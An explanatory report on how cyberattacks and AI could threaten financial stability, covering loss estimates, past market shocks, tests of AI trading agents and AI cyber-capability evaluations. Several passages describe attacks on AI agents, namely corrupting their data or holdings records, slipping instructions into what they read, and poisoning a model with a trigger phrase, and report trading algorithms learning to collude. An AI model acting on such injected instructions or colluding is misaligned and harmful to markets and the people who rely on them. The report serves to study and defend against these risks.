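The largest published estimate comes from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In October 2023 they estimated that an attack on a major payment system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This figure is the output lost compared with a world without the attack, not stolen money, bank losses or insurance claims. It is about 0.7% of world output over five years, which is more than $500 trillion.

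The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of the losses from three versions of the attack, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The average is so close to the lowest figure that the most severe version can have a weight of at most about 9%. A modest change in the weights would therefore change the average a lot.

The $3.5 trillion estimate is the cost if such an attack happens, not a forecast. If the chance of one within five years were 1%, the expected loss would be $35 billion, and if the chance were 0.1%, it would be $3.5 billion. Lloyd's insurers sell cover against cyberattacks and benefit when companies take the danger seriously, which is a reason to look closely at the estimate's assumptions.

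### Failures at several institutions at once

The exercises differ most in how they treat people's reactions and simultaneous failures.

| Exercise | Successful attack assumed? | Reactions | Several failures at once? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenbach and colleagues | Yes | None, or banks stop paying at a fixed threshold | Yes, through a supplier or a group of small banks | Not estimated |
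| Duffie and Younger | Yes | Depositors withdraw at preset rates | Discussed but not calculated | Not estimated |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes | Borrowers pay more for loans | Yes, but only by coincidence | Based on security ratings and an assumed average |
| ECB, 2024 | Yes | Banks describe or carry out their recovery | Same scenario for all, but each bank assessed separately | Not estimated |
| CBEST | No, testers try to get in | Real staff and defences respond | No | Not estimated |

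Kahn and colleagues let several lenders fail on the same day, but treat each failure as independent. On the worst 1% of simulated days, the failures disrupted between $50 billion and more than $250 billion of loans. If ten lenders each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, it is practically impossible for all ten to fail together. But if all ten rely on one supplier that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that they all stop is also 1 in 1,000.

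Adrian and colleagues expect AI to make simultaneous and related attacks more likely. If the repo simulation included such attacks but kept each lender's chance of failing the same, the average loss would not change, but losses would fall on fewer, much worse days. Reporting only average losses could therefore obscure the main danger from AI.

Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, combine data on thousands of financial institutions and technology firms into an index of how vulnerable the US financial system is to cyberattacks, and link it to geopolitical risk, malware incidents and the time of year. Work like this may lead to better measures of how likely a crisis is. An index can show that the danger is rising, but it can't be turned into a probability because there are no past crises caused by cyberattacks to compare it with.

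Supervisors have begun to test some of AI's effects one at a time. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on whether AI systems copy one another when markets are under stress and make a sell-off worse. The Bank's cyber stress tests examine how firms respond when payments fail. An AI-assisted attack could cause both problems at once, with trading programs selling while several banks could not make payments.

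The suppliers that banks share would have to take part in any test of that. A new British regime will give regulators direct oversight of the most important suppliers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), which supervises British banks, expected the first to be designated later in the year. But in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal, a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies before the end of the year.

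## How automated traders respond to shocks and false news

Computer programs place most of the orders on American stock exchanges, but the simulations of missed payments do not include these programs. Trading records show how such programs behaved during real shocks, and researchers have begun to test newer AI systems in small artificial markets.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The CFTC wrote that report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Their final report of 30 September, listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, explains the crash minute by minute.

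Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

The weakness of this rule is that volume can rise without new buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They normally hold very little, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders double that volume to 20,000 by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have appeared.

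Just after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders in the E-Mini market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to rise even though the fund's program was still selling.

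Individual shares fared worse. The sudden drop triggered safety checks that stopped many firms' trading programs so staff could find out whether the data were wrong. With so many buyers gone, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

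The final report noted that doubts about the accuracy of market data can make trading programs pause, which leaves fewer buyers and sellers. An attacker could raise the same doubts by delaying or corrupting a widely used price feed. Each firm would be sensible to stop trading on prices it didn't trust, but if they all stopped together, the market would lose its buyers.

The official account of the 2010 flash crash did not blame an attacker. In 2015, however, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. On the day of the crash, these orders were worth up to about $200 million. They made selling pressure look heavier than it was, both to people and to trading programs. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash, since he had turned his program off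 shortly before the steepest fall. His case shows that someone can feed false information to trading programs without breaking into any system, because the programs read one another's orders.

### The hacked Associated Press account

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to claim falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Nearly all American markets fell within three minutes, according to Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The S&P 500 lost 0.8%, which Reuters valued at $136.5 billion, according to KQED. Oil prices also fell, and traders moved money into US government bonds (Associated Press, 2013).

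The agency denied the story at 1:12 through another account, and the White House said the president was fine. Share prices recovered within three or four minutes of the fall. Twitter suspended the hacked account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

Professional traders could also check the story against AP's own news wire, where it never appeared, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes. The story would have been harder to disprove if the hackers had also controlled the wire.

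The speed of the fall suggests that programs reading the news did much of the selling, but people can also sell within three minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's President Assad, claimed responsibility for the hack, according to Memmott (2013). Nothing suggests that the group bet on the fall, although anyone who knew the tweet was coming could have.

### The Pentagon image and two later false reports

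On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% shortly after 10 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called this possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. The dip lasted a few minutes according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023), and at least ten according to TRT World. Kertscher reported in PolitiFact that local authorities debunked the image within 20 minutes.

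The evidence that the image caused the fall is weaker than the evidence for the 2013 tweet. A 0.3% move is ordinary on most trading days, and Snopes said only that the image may have caused the dip. But the timing fits, since the index fell 0.26% in the four minutes after one prominent user shared the image. An analyst quoted by The Star thought trading machines had picked up the false news.

Two more recent cases involved ordinary text. On 9 January 2024, a hacker used the SEC's X account to post falsely that the regulator had approved funds that hold bitcoin. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the post.

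On 7 April 2025, during a panic over American tariffs, social media accounts and then news organisations wrongly reported that the White House was considering a 90-day pause. American shares gained more than $2 trillion in about ten minutes, then lost most of it once the White House denied the report. The false report apparently came from a misreading of a television interview, not an attack.

| Shock | Move in prices | Time until most of it reversed | What helped to end it |
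|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's selling program, 2010 | Index futures down about 5% in under five minutes | About 15 minutes | A five-second pause, then returning buyers |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | S&P 500 down 0.8% | 3–4 minutes | Denials by the agency and the White House |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | A few minutes to at least ten | A denial by local officials |
| Tariff report, 2025 | S&P 500 up several per cent | Under half an hour | A denial by the White House |

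The tariff report moved prices far more than the tweet or the image did, although its content was less frightening than an explosion. Markets were already under stress, and the report concerned the decision investors were waiting for. This fits the argument that an attacker's timing matters, but we cannot separate the effect of the stress from the importance of the news in a single case.

Both later stories were also plausible. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds the day after the false post, and President Trump announced a 90-day pause two days after the false report. Traders may be more likely to believe a false announcement of something they already expect than an invented disaster. AI can help write such a story or fake a photograph for it, but the hackers of 2013 and 2024 were helped most by the accounts they had taken over.

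### Corrupting the data that trading programs use

An attacker who corrupts a firm's private data feed may go unnoticed for longer than one who spreads false news, because false news also reaches people who can expose it. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), Nehemya and colleagues calculated a pattern of changes to add to a stream of share prices. The changes were too small to stand out, but they fooled three trading algorithms, including some whose inner workings the researchers had not used. To do this to a real firm, an attacker would first have to get between the firm and its source of prices.

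AI agents can be misled in more ways because they also read text and keep records. TradeTrap, a 2025 test, tampered with one part of an agent at a time, such as its market information or its record of what it owned. In simulated trading on past US share prices, a small change to one part could lead an agent to put far too much money into a few shares and lose heavily. Falsifying an agent's record of its holdings is a small-scale integrity attack, since the agent may trade correctly based on a false balance.

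*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines security failures in academic trading schemes based on language models. It cites TradeTrap and a newer system, AutoRedTrader, which automatically feeds artificial misinformation to trading agents to find out what misleads them. Such a system can help defenders fix an agent's weaknesses, but it can also help attackers choose which false information to spread.

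Attackers could also plant harmful examples in the data a model learns from, corrupting it before anyone uses it to trade. This is data poisoning in the strict sense. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The number needed was about the same for small models and for models more than 20 times larger. If many firms' agents were built on one poisoned model, a headline containing the phrase could disable them all at once. The researchers did not test this, and making a model place harmful trades would probably be harder than making it produce gibberish.

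These experiments show that an attacker can mislead a trading program, but not that the market would then fall. One misled firm loses money to the firms that trade with it, and the harm may not spread further. To move the whole market, an attacker has to mislead many firms in the same direction or frighten away the firms that would otherwise buy.

### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

A small shock can become a large one when traders follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had four language models play a trading game that 32 finance professionals in London had played in an earlier study. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

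In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier traders did. The price starts at 50 and then follows the trades. If the first trader buys, she has probably received a good signal, so the price rises to 70. A second purchase raises it to

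100 × 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.

In this version, traders never profit from copying others, because the price already reflects everything they could learn from the crowd. Suppose the price is 70 and the next trader gets a bad signal. Her signal cancels out the first trader's good one, so she expects the asset to be worth 50 and should sell.

In another version, the price responds more slowly because whoever sets it thinks most trades are random. Two purchases raise it only to about 58. The traders, however, know that nearly all the trades reflect real signals. To a trader who has seen two purchases and received a bad signal, the asset is worth about 69, so she would profit from herding, which means ignoring her own information and following the crowd, in this case by buying.

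The AI traders followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The professionals traded in the same direction whatever their signal in 19% of decisions in the first version and 12% in the second. The AI traders did so in 9% of decisions in the first version, always against the crowd, and 0% in the second.

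This is good evidence that AI traders don't necessarily panic just because others do, but they avoided herding partly by mistake. Hansen and Lee had a model examine the traders' written explanations and found that nearly two-thirds worked out the asset's value from the private signal alone, ignoring the information in earlier trades. In the second version, herding would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions, but the AI traders never herded.

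The models' low rate of herding may disappear once firms adapt them to make money from trading. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Herding of this kind can also bring prices closer to an asset's true value, although it makes them move more abruptly. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, his discussion of the study, Liu stresses that AI could increase or reduce herding and that herding could help or harm stability.

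### Traders who don't copy each other but act alike

Traders can all sell at once without copying each other. In the second version of the game, three of the four models followed their own signals every time, and they made different trades because the game gave them different signals. If an attacker had sent all eight traders the same false bad signal, they would all have tried to sell. The professionals followed their own signals in only about half of their decisions, so a group of them would probably have been more divided.

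The models' explanations also suggest when such selling would stop. A trader who relies only on a bad signal values the asset at 30, because it has a 30% chance of being worth 100. She sells above 30, does nothing at 30 and buys below it. In one round, when the price was exactly 30, every trader based on Claude 3.5 declined to trade on a bad signal. In another, when the price had fallen to 15.52, two AI traders bought despite a bad signal. So the same reasoning can produce a wave of selling, then a market with no trades, then a recovery.

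Real traders would have more trouble than traders in the game finding the price at which to buy. Everyone in the game knows that the asset is worth 0 or 100 and that signals are 70% accurate, but nobody would know the equivalent figures after a cyberattack on an exchange. AI investors who share information could therefore still leave together, as in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, even if AI traders never imitate anyone.

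Hansen and Lee also found that the models could misread a signal whose meaning conflicted with their expectations. When red stood for good news and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions were the opposite of what the signals indicated. Claude 3.5 got every one wrong, but the more advanced Claude 3.7 did well. Much more capable models have replaced both, so this weakness has probably shrunk. Better models may still act alike, because models that all draw the correct conclusion from the same data will make the same trade, even if the data are false.

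### How instructions change the market

Language models do not trade for profit unless instructed to. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) tested eight GPT-4o traders in a simulated market for a single stock. Each share paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth $1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28. Some traders were told to provide liquidity by always offering to buy and sell, some to speculate, and some to be optimistic.

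When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28, but when it started at $56, it was still far too high after 15 rounds. Two of the eight AI traders had instructions to believe that prices should be higher, so this doesn't show that AI traders are naturally prone to bubbles. Lopez-Lira found that the models followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. An attacker who could slip a new instruction into what such an agent reads might therefore turn it into a seller that ignored its losses.

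In a later version, Lopez-Lira let nine traders send one another messages. Two "influencers" tried to manipulate the price, four traders tended to follow others, two bought and sold according to the share's value, and one distrusted the majority. The influencers called the share cheap at $28, the followers repeated this, and the price rose 10% to $30.80. Then the influencers called it expensive, and the price fell back. The two value investors profited by selling near the top, which helped end the bubble.

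The simulation shows how a false story could spread among AI agents, but the followers in it followed others because they were instructed to. Hansen and Lee's traders had no such instructions and mostly ignored the crowd. A real market would contain both kinds of trader, but nobody has measured the proportions.

Other experiments also give mixed results. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used language models to repeat a classic experiment in which people reliably produce bubbles and crashes even though they know what the asset is worth. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) reports that some of these markets contained 20 copies of the same model. The language models did not reliably reproduce the large bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's, which is a risk when those strategies are wrong.

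The same survey describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI agents, in which rumours and trust in prominent voices led to crashes. The agents were meant to behave like human investors, but language models may not do this well. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models change their trading style for the same reasons as people, such as a dislike of losses, and found only a partial match. A crash in such a simulation shows that a rumour could be enough to cause one, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

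The results about the supply of buyers and sellers are more worrying in the case of an attack. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated well-known auction experiments in which people quickly find the price that balances supply and demand. Markets of language models found it more slowly or never did, which suggests that they might also be slow to recover from a shock. In a simulation by Vidler and a co-author, giving the model a slight bias against trading stopped trading completely. Such a small change would be hard to notice in any one agent's behaviour.

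### Algorithms that learn to collude

Trading programs can also learn to act together without being told to or communicating with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated programs that learned by trial and error. The programs ended up trading less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits.

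The programs came to trade cautiously in one of two ways, as Lopez-Lira summarises. In the first, they treat a large price move as a sign that one of them has traded too aggressively, and respond by trading aggressively too, so for a while none of them earns the extra profit that caution brings. The threat of this response keeps them all cautious. In the second, the programs share a bias in how they learn. When an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, the program stops trying such trades and never learns that they would have been profitable on average.

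Colliard, Foucault and Lovo found a related effect in programs that quote prices to buyers and sellers. The programs charged more than the competitive price, and their margins grew when their risk of trading with better-informed customers fell. Customers of such programs would pay too much to trade, even on calm days.

The two studies show that separately owned programs can settle into the same behaviour without exchanging messages. A regulator who looked for an agreement between the owners would not find one, and the owners might not know that their programs would all respond to the same trigger. Neither study simulated a cyberattack or a crash, so they are indirect evidence about both.

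### What could make a crash last

Prices recovered within minutes after the crashes and false reports on record, with no known lasting harm to the financial system. False news stopped moving prices once a trusted source denied it, and investors with cash were ready to buy. A hostile state could undermine both conditions, for instance by taking over the accounts that would issue the denial or disabling the payment systems that buyers rely on. It could also make part of the false story true. If traders read that a clearing house had lost its records and the clearing house really was offline, a denial would not be enough to reassure them.

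A brief fall in prices can also do lasting damage if lenders demand more margin from investors who borrowed to buy shares, and sell the shares of those who can't pay. A fall just before the close of trading would be a particular problem, because firms use closing prices to calculate margin and value funds. After the 2010 crash, prices had more than an hour to recover before the close.

Experiments have barely tested this mechanism. Hansen and Lee's traders bought or sold one unit at a time and could not borrow, so no lender could force them to sell. Lopez-Lira's later version includes borrowing, demands for more collateral and forced sales, so it could be used to test this. Real markets also link thousands of shares, bonds and derivatives, so investors who lose money in one may have to sell in another.

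The slowness of language models also limits what can be learned from the experiments. Lopez-Lira had to run his market in rounds because the models took too long to respond for him to match their orders in real time. The high-frequency programs of 2010 traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. For now, language models are therefore more likely to affect decisions that take minutes or hours, such as whether to keep lending to a bank or believe a report that its records are gone. Faster, simpler programs would then trade on the resulting price moves.

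## What tests show about AI systems as attackers and defenders

Language models are too slow to compete with the fastest trading programs, but an intruder in a bank's network can spend days on an attack. Researchers test models on this slower work using real software and simulated networks (cyber ranges).

### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and taking over a network

To break in through software, an attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to take control of a computer or damage it) and then move between machines on the network. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a flaw that might let attackers knock a system offline but could not write a working exploit for it.

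When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The model improved most at writing exploits. It produced 181 that worked against flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack. Attackers need this skill because modern software has several layers of protection. A browser,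 for instance, runs each web page's code in a sandbox, which is meant to keep that code from reaching the rest of the computer.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a widely used database program and a common browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, however, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

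### The 32-step network

The best-known test of a whole intrusion is The Last Ones, a cyber range built by the British government's AI Security Institute. It simulates a small company's network and divides an attack on it into 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it and take full control without human help. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but it did not base this figure on a timed trial.

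Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, according to the ESRB, or about 11 of the 32. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. A month later a newer version of it finished in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

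With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. But the jump from no model finishing to several finishing within a few months is real, and it did not require a huge improvement at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 96.3% of the time would finish and take over the network in 30% of attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). Raising its reliability to 98.4% per step would double that to 60%.

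The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. They usually measure this in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word long. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on this range. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished with a budget below 30 million, so a test with a limit below that would have found that none of them could do it.

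On the AI Security Institute's shorter cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds roughly five points, and reaching 50% would take some 650 million tokens. The institute paid at most $60 for each attempt with 50 million tokens, so at the same prices an attempt with 650 million would cost less than $800, a negligible expense for a state.

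The institute also tracks how long a task models can handle, measured by the time an expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By the following spring, the best models had reached about two hours with the same number of tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

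### The strongest models of late 2026

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately planted a weak route through it and gave it hardly any defences. The AI Security Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many of the usual security practices. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. On 1 December 2026, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

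| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

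In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do on its ranges before.

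The institute switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse this kind of work. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than the designers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models still had no passwords but in effect started from inside. The results are therefore much better evidence about what a model can do after getting in than about whether it can get in. The next version of the range will test these two abilities separately.

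OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level. It gives a model this rating if the model can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. Zero Energy supports the rating under the second criterion. Irregular's results give weaker support under the first, because GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because an attacker can often take over a network by combining mistakes in its setup, without breaking the best-protected product on it.

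Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, but those results can't be compared directly with results for OpenAI's models. Some public tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on one of them, ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

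Safeguards and restricted access matter less once a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, because anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi, whose developer released its weights in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. In July, the institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between about March and June 2027.

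### Success measured in money

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold digital assets and pay them out according to their code. Because the code and the balance are both public, researchers can measure precisely how much money an attack could steal. In late 2025, Anthropic and researchers in its fellowship programme collected 405 contracts that thieves had stolen from since 2020 and let ten AI models attack them on a simulated blockchain. Together, the models stole $550 million in simulated money from 207 of the contracts.

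The models' training data may have included accounts of many of those thefts. A fairer test used contracts that thieves had robbed after March 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took a total of $4.6 million from these contracts.

The researchers then had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, which a thief could have used to take $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or about 8 cents per contract. If the same search had cost half as much, the profit would have been $1,956, about nine times as much. Falling model prices could make theft worthwhile quite suddenly, even if the models got no better at finding flaws.

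Banks are harder to rob this way because a smart contract pays out immediately and irreversibly, whereas a bank can question a strange transfer, delay it or sometimes recover the money. Profit is also a poor measure of the threat from a hostile state, which might willingly spend far more than $168 to stop a clearing house for a day, even if it stole nothing.

### How a patch helps attackers

If victims are slow to repair known flaws, attackers can exploit those instead of zero-days. Security specialists call a flaw that is already public an N-day, and the period before a victim installs the patch the patch gap. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

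If a new version of a program rejects long messages that the old version accepted, anyone who compares the two can learn that long messages caused problems in the old version. Working out how to exploit that flaw used to take a specialist days or weeks, but AI can now do much of this work.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, calculates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. By 2025 the average was negative, because attackers exploited so many flaws before a patch existed.

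AI cannot explain most of this fall. As recently as 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to the AI Security Institute, and by then the average was already down to days. The figures probably also exaggerate the trend, because they include only flaws that somebody has attacked. A flaw from 2025 that attackers first use in 2027 is not yet in the 2025 average, while the averages for older years already include such slow cases.

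By shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, AI removes much of the safety that the best-run banks gained by patching quickly. If attackers need five days, a bank that installs patches in three days has no exposure. If they need only a few hours, that bank is exposed for nearly three days. A bank that takes 30 days to install patches is affected proportionally less, because its exposure rises from 25 days to almost 30.

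### AI systems as defenders

Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. In early November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC credits AI with speeding up both the discovery and repair of flaws.

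False alarms can cancel out much of this benefit, because somebody has to check every report. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found in mid-2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports described a real vulnerability. AI had written many of the others, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

Stronger models seem to do much better. Specialists who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed with its rating of the flaw's severity in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse. Few of those reports can have been false alarms, though someone may have removed weaker ones before the review.

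Repairs were much slower than discovery. When Anthropic published its findings in April, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. AI can also write patches. The best measurement of its speed and reliability comes from a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. The organisers hid 63 flaws in real programs. Seven teams' automated systems found 54 of them and correctly patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had patched a quarter of the hidden flaws. In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about.

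A competition can judge a patch by checking that it blocks the attack and that the program still passes its tests. A bank also has to check functions that nobody wrote a test for, such as a calculation that runs once a year. A patch written in 45 minutes may therefore still need weeks of checking, which is the stage AI has shortened least.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attacks suit automation better than defence does. An attacking program gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit works, so it can keep trying until one does. Defence often has no such feedback, and a mistake can take down the system it was meant to protect (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A person therefore has to approve each action and answer for it. Tests by the AI Security Institute support part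 of this argument, since extra computing helped most on tasks where a model could check its own work.

Defenders also help attackers when they publish their repairs. A thousand Linux patches in a month make the system safer for everyone who installs them, but each patch gives attackers a clue to a flaw in systems that haven't installed it. The ESRB adds that some open-source projects cannot fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, and that many old systems were never designed to be secure.

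The argument that AI favors defenders is mostly about the long run. Developers can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, while outsiders often have to work without the source code. A repair also removes a flaw permanently, so if a program has a limited number of flaws, attackers should eventually run out of flaws to exploit.

How soon that happens depends on how thorough the defenders are. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that AI can find, and its developers repair 95 of them. An attacker who finds 20 of the original 100 at random still has a 68% chance of finding at least one that was not repaired. If the developers repair 99, the chance falls to 20%. Defenders therefore gain little until they have repaired nearly all the flaws. They would do better than these figures if both sides used similar models that found the same flaws first, and worse if developers kept adding new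 flaws or customers did not install the patches.

The evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage in the short run, mainly because finding flaws has become much faster and installing repairs has not. Who will have the advantage in the long run is less certain. A cloud company that updates all its servers in an afternoon may well end up safer than it was before AI, but a bank with software from the 1980s might not, because it can leave a known flaw unrepaired for years for fear of breaking the program.

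So far, real attacks have changed less than the test scores. In September 2026, British officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. By late November, the NCSC had noticed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers presumably have little reason to use a zero-day against victims who have not yet patched older, known flaws.

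### Defenders, mainframes and money

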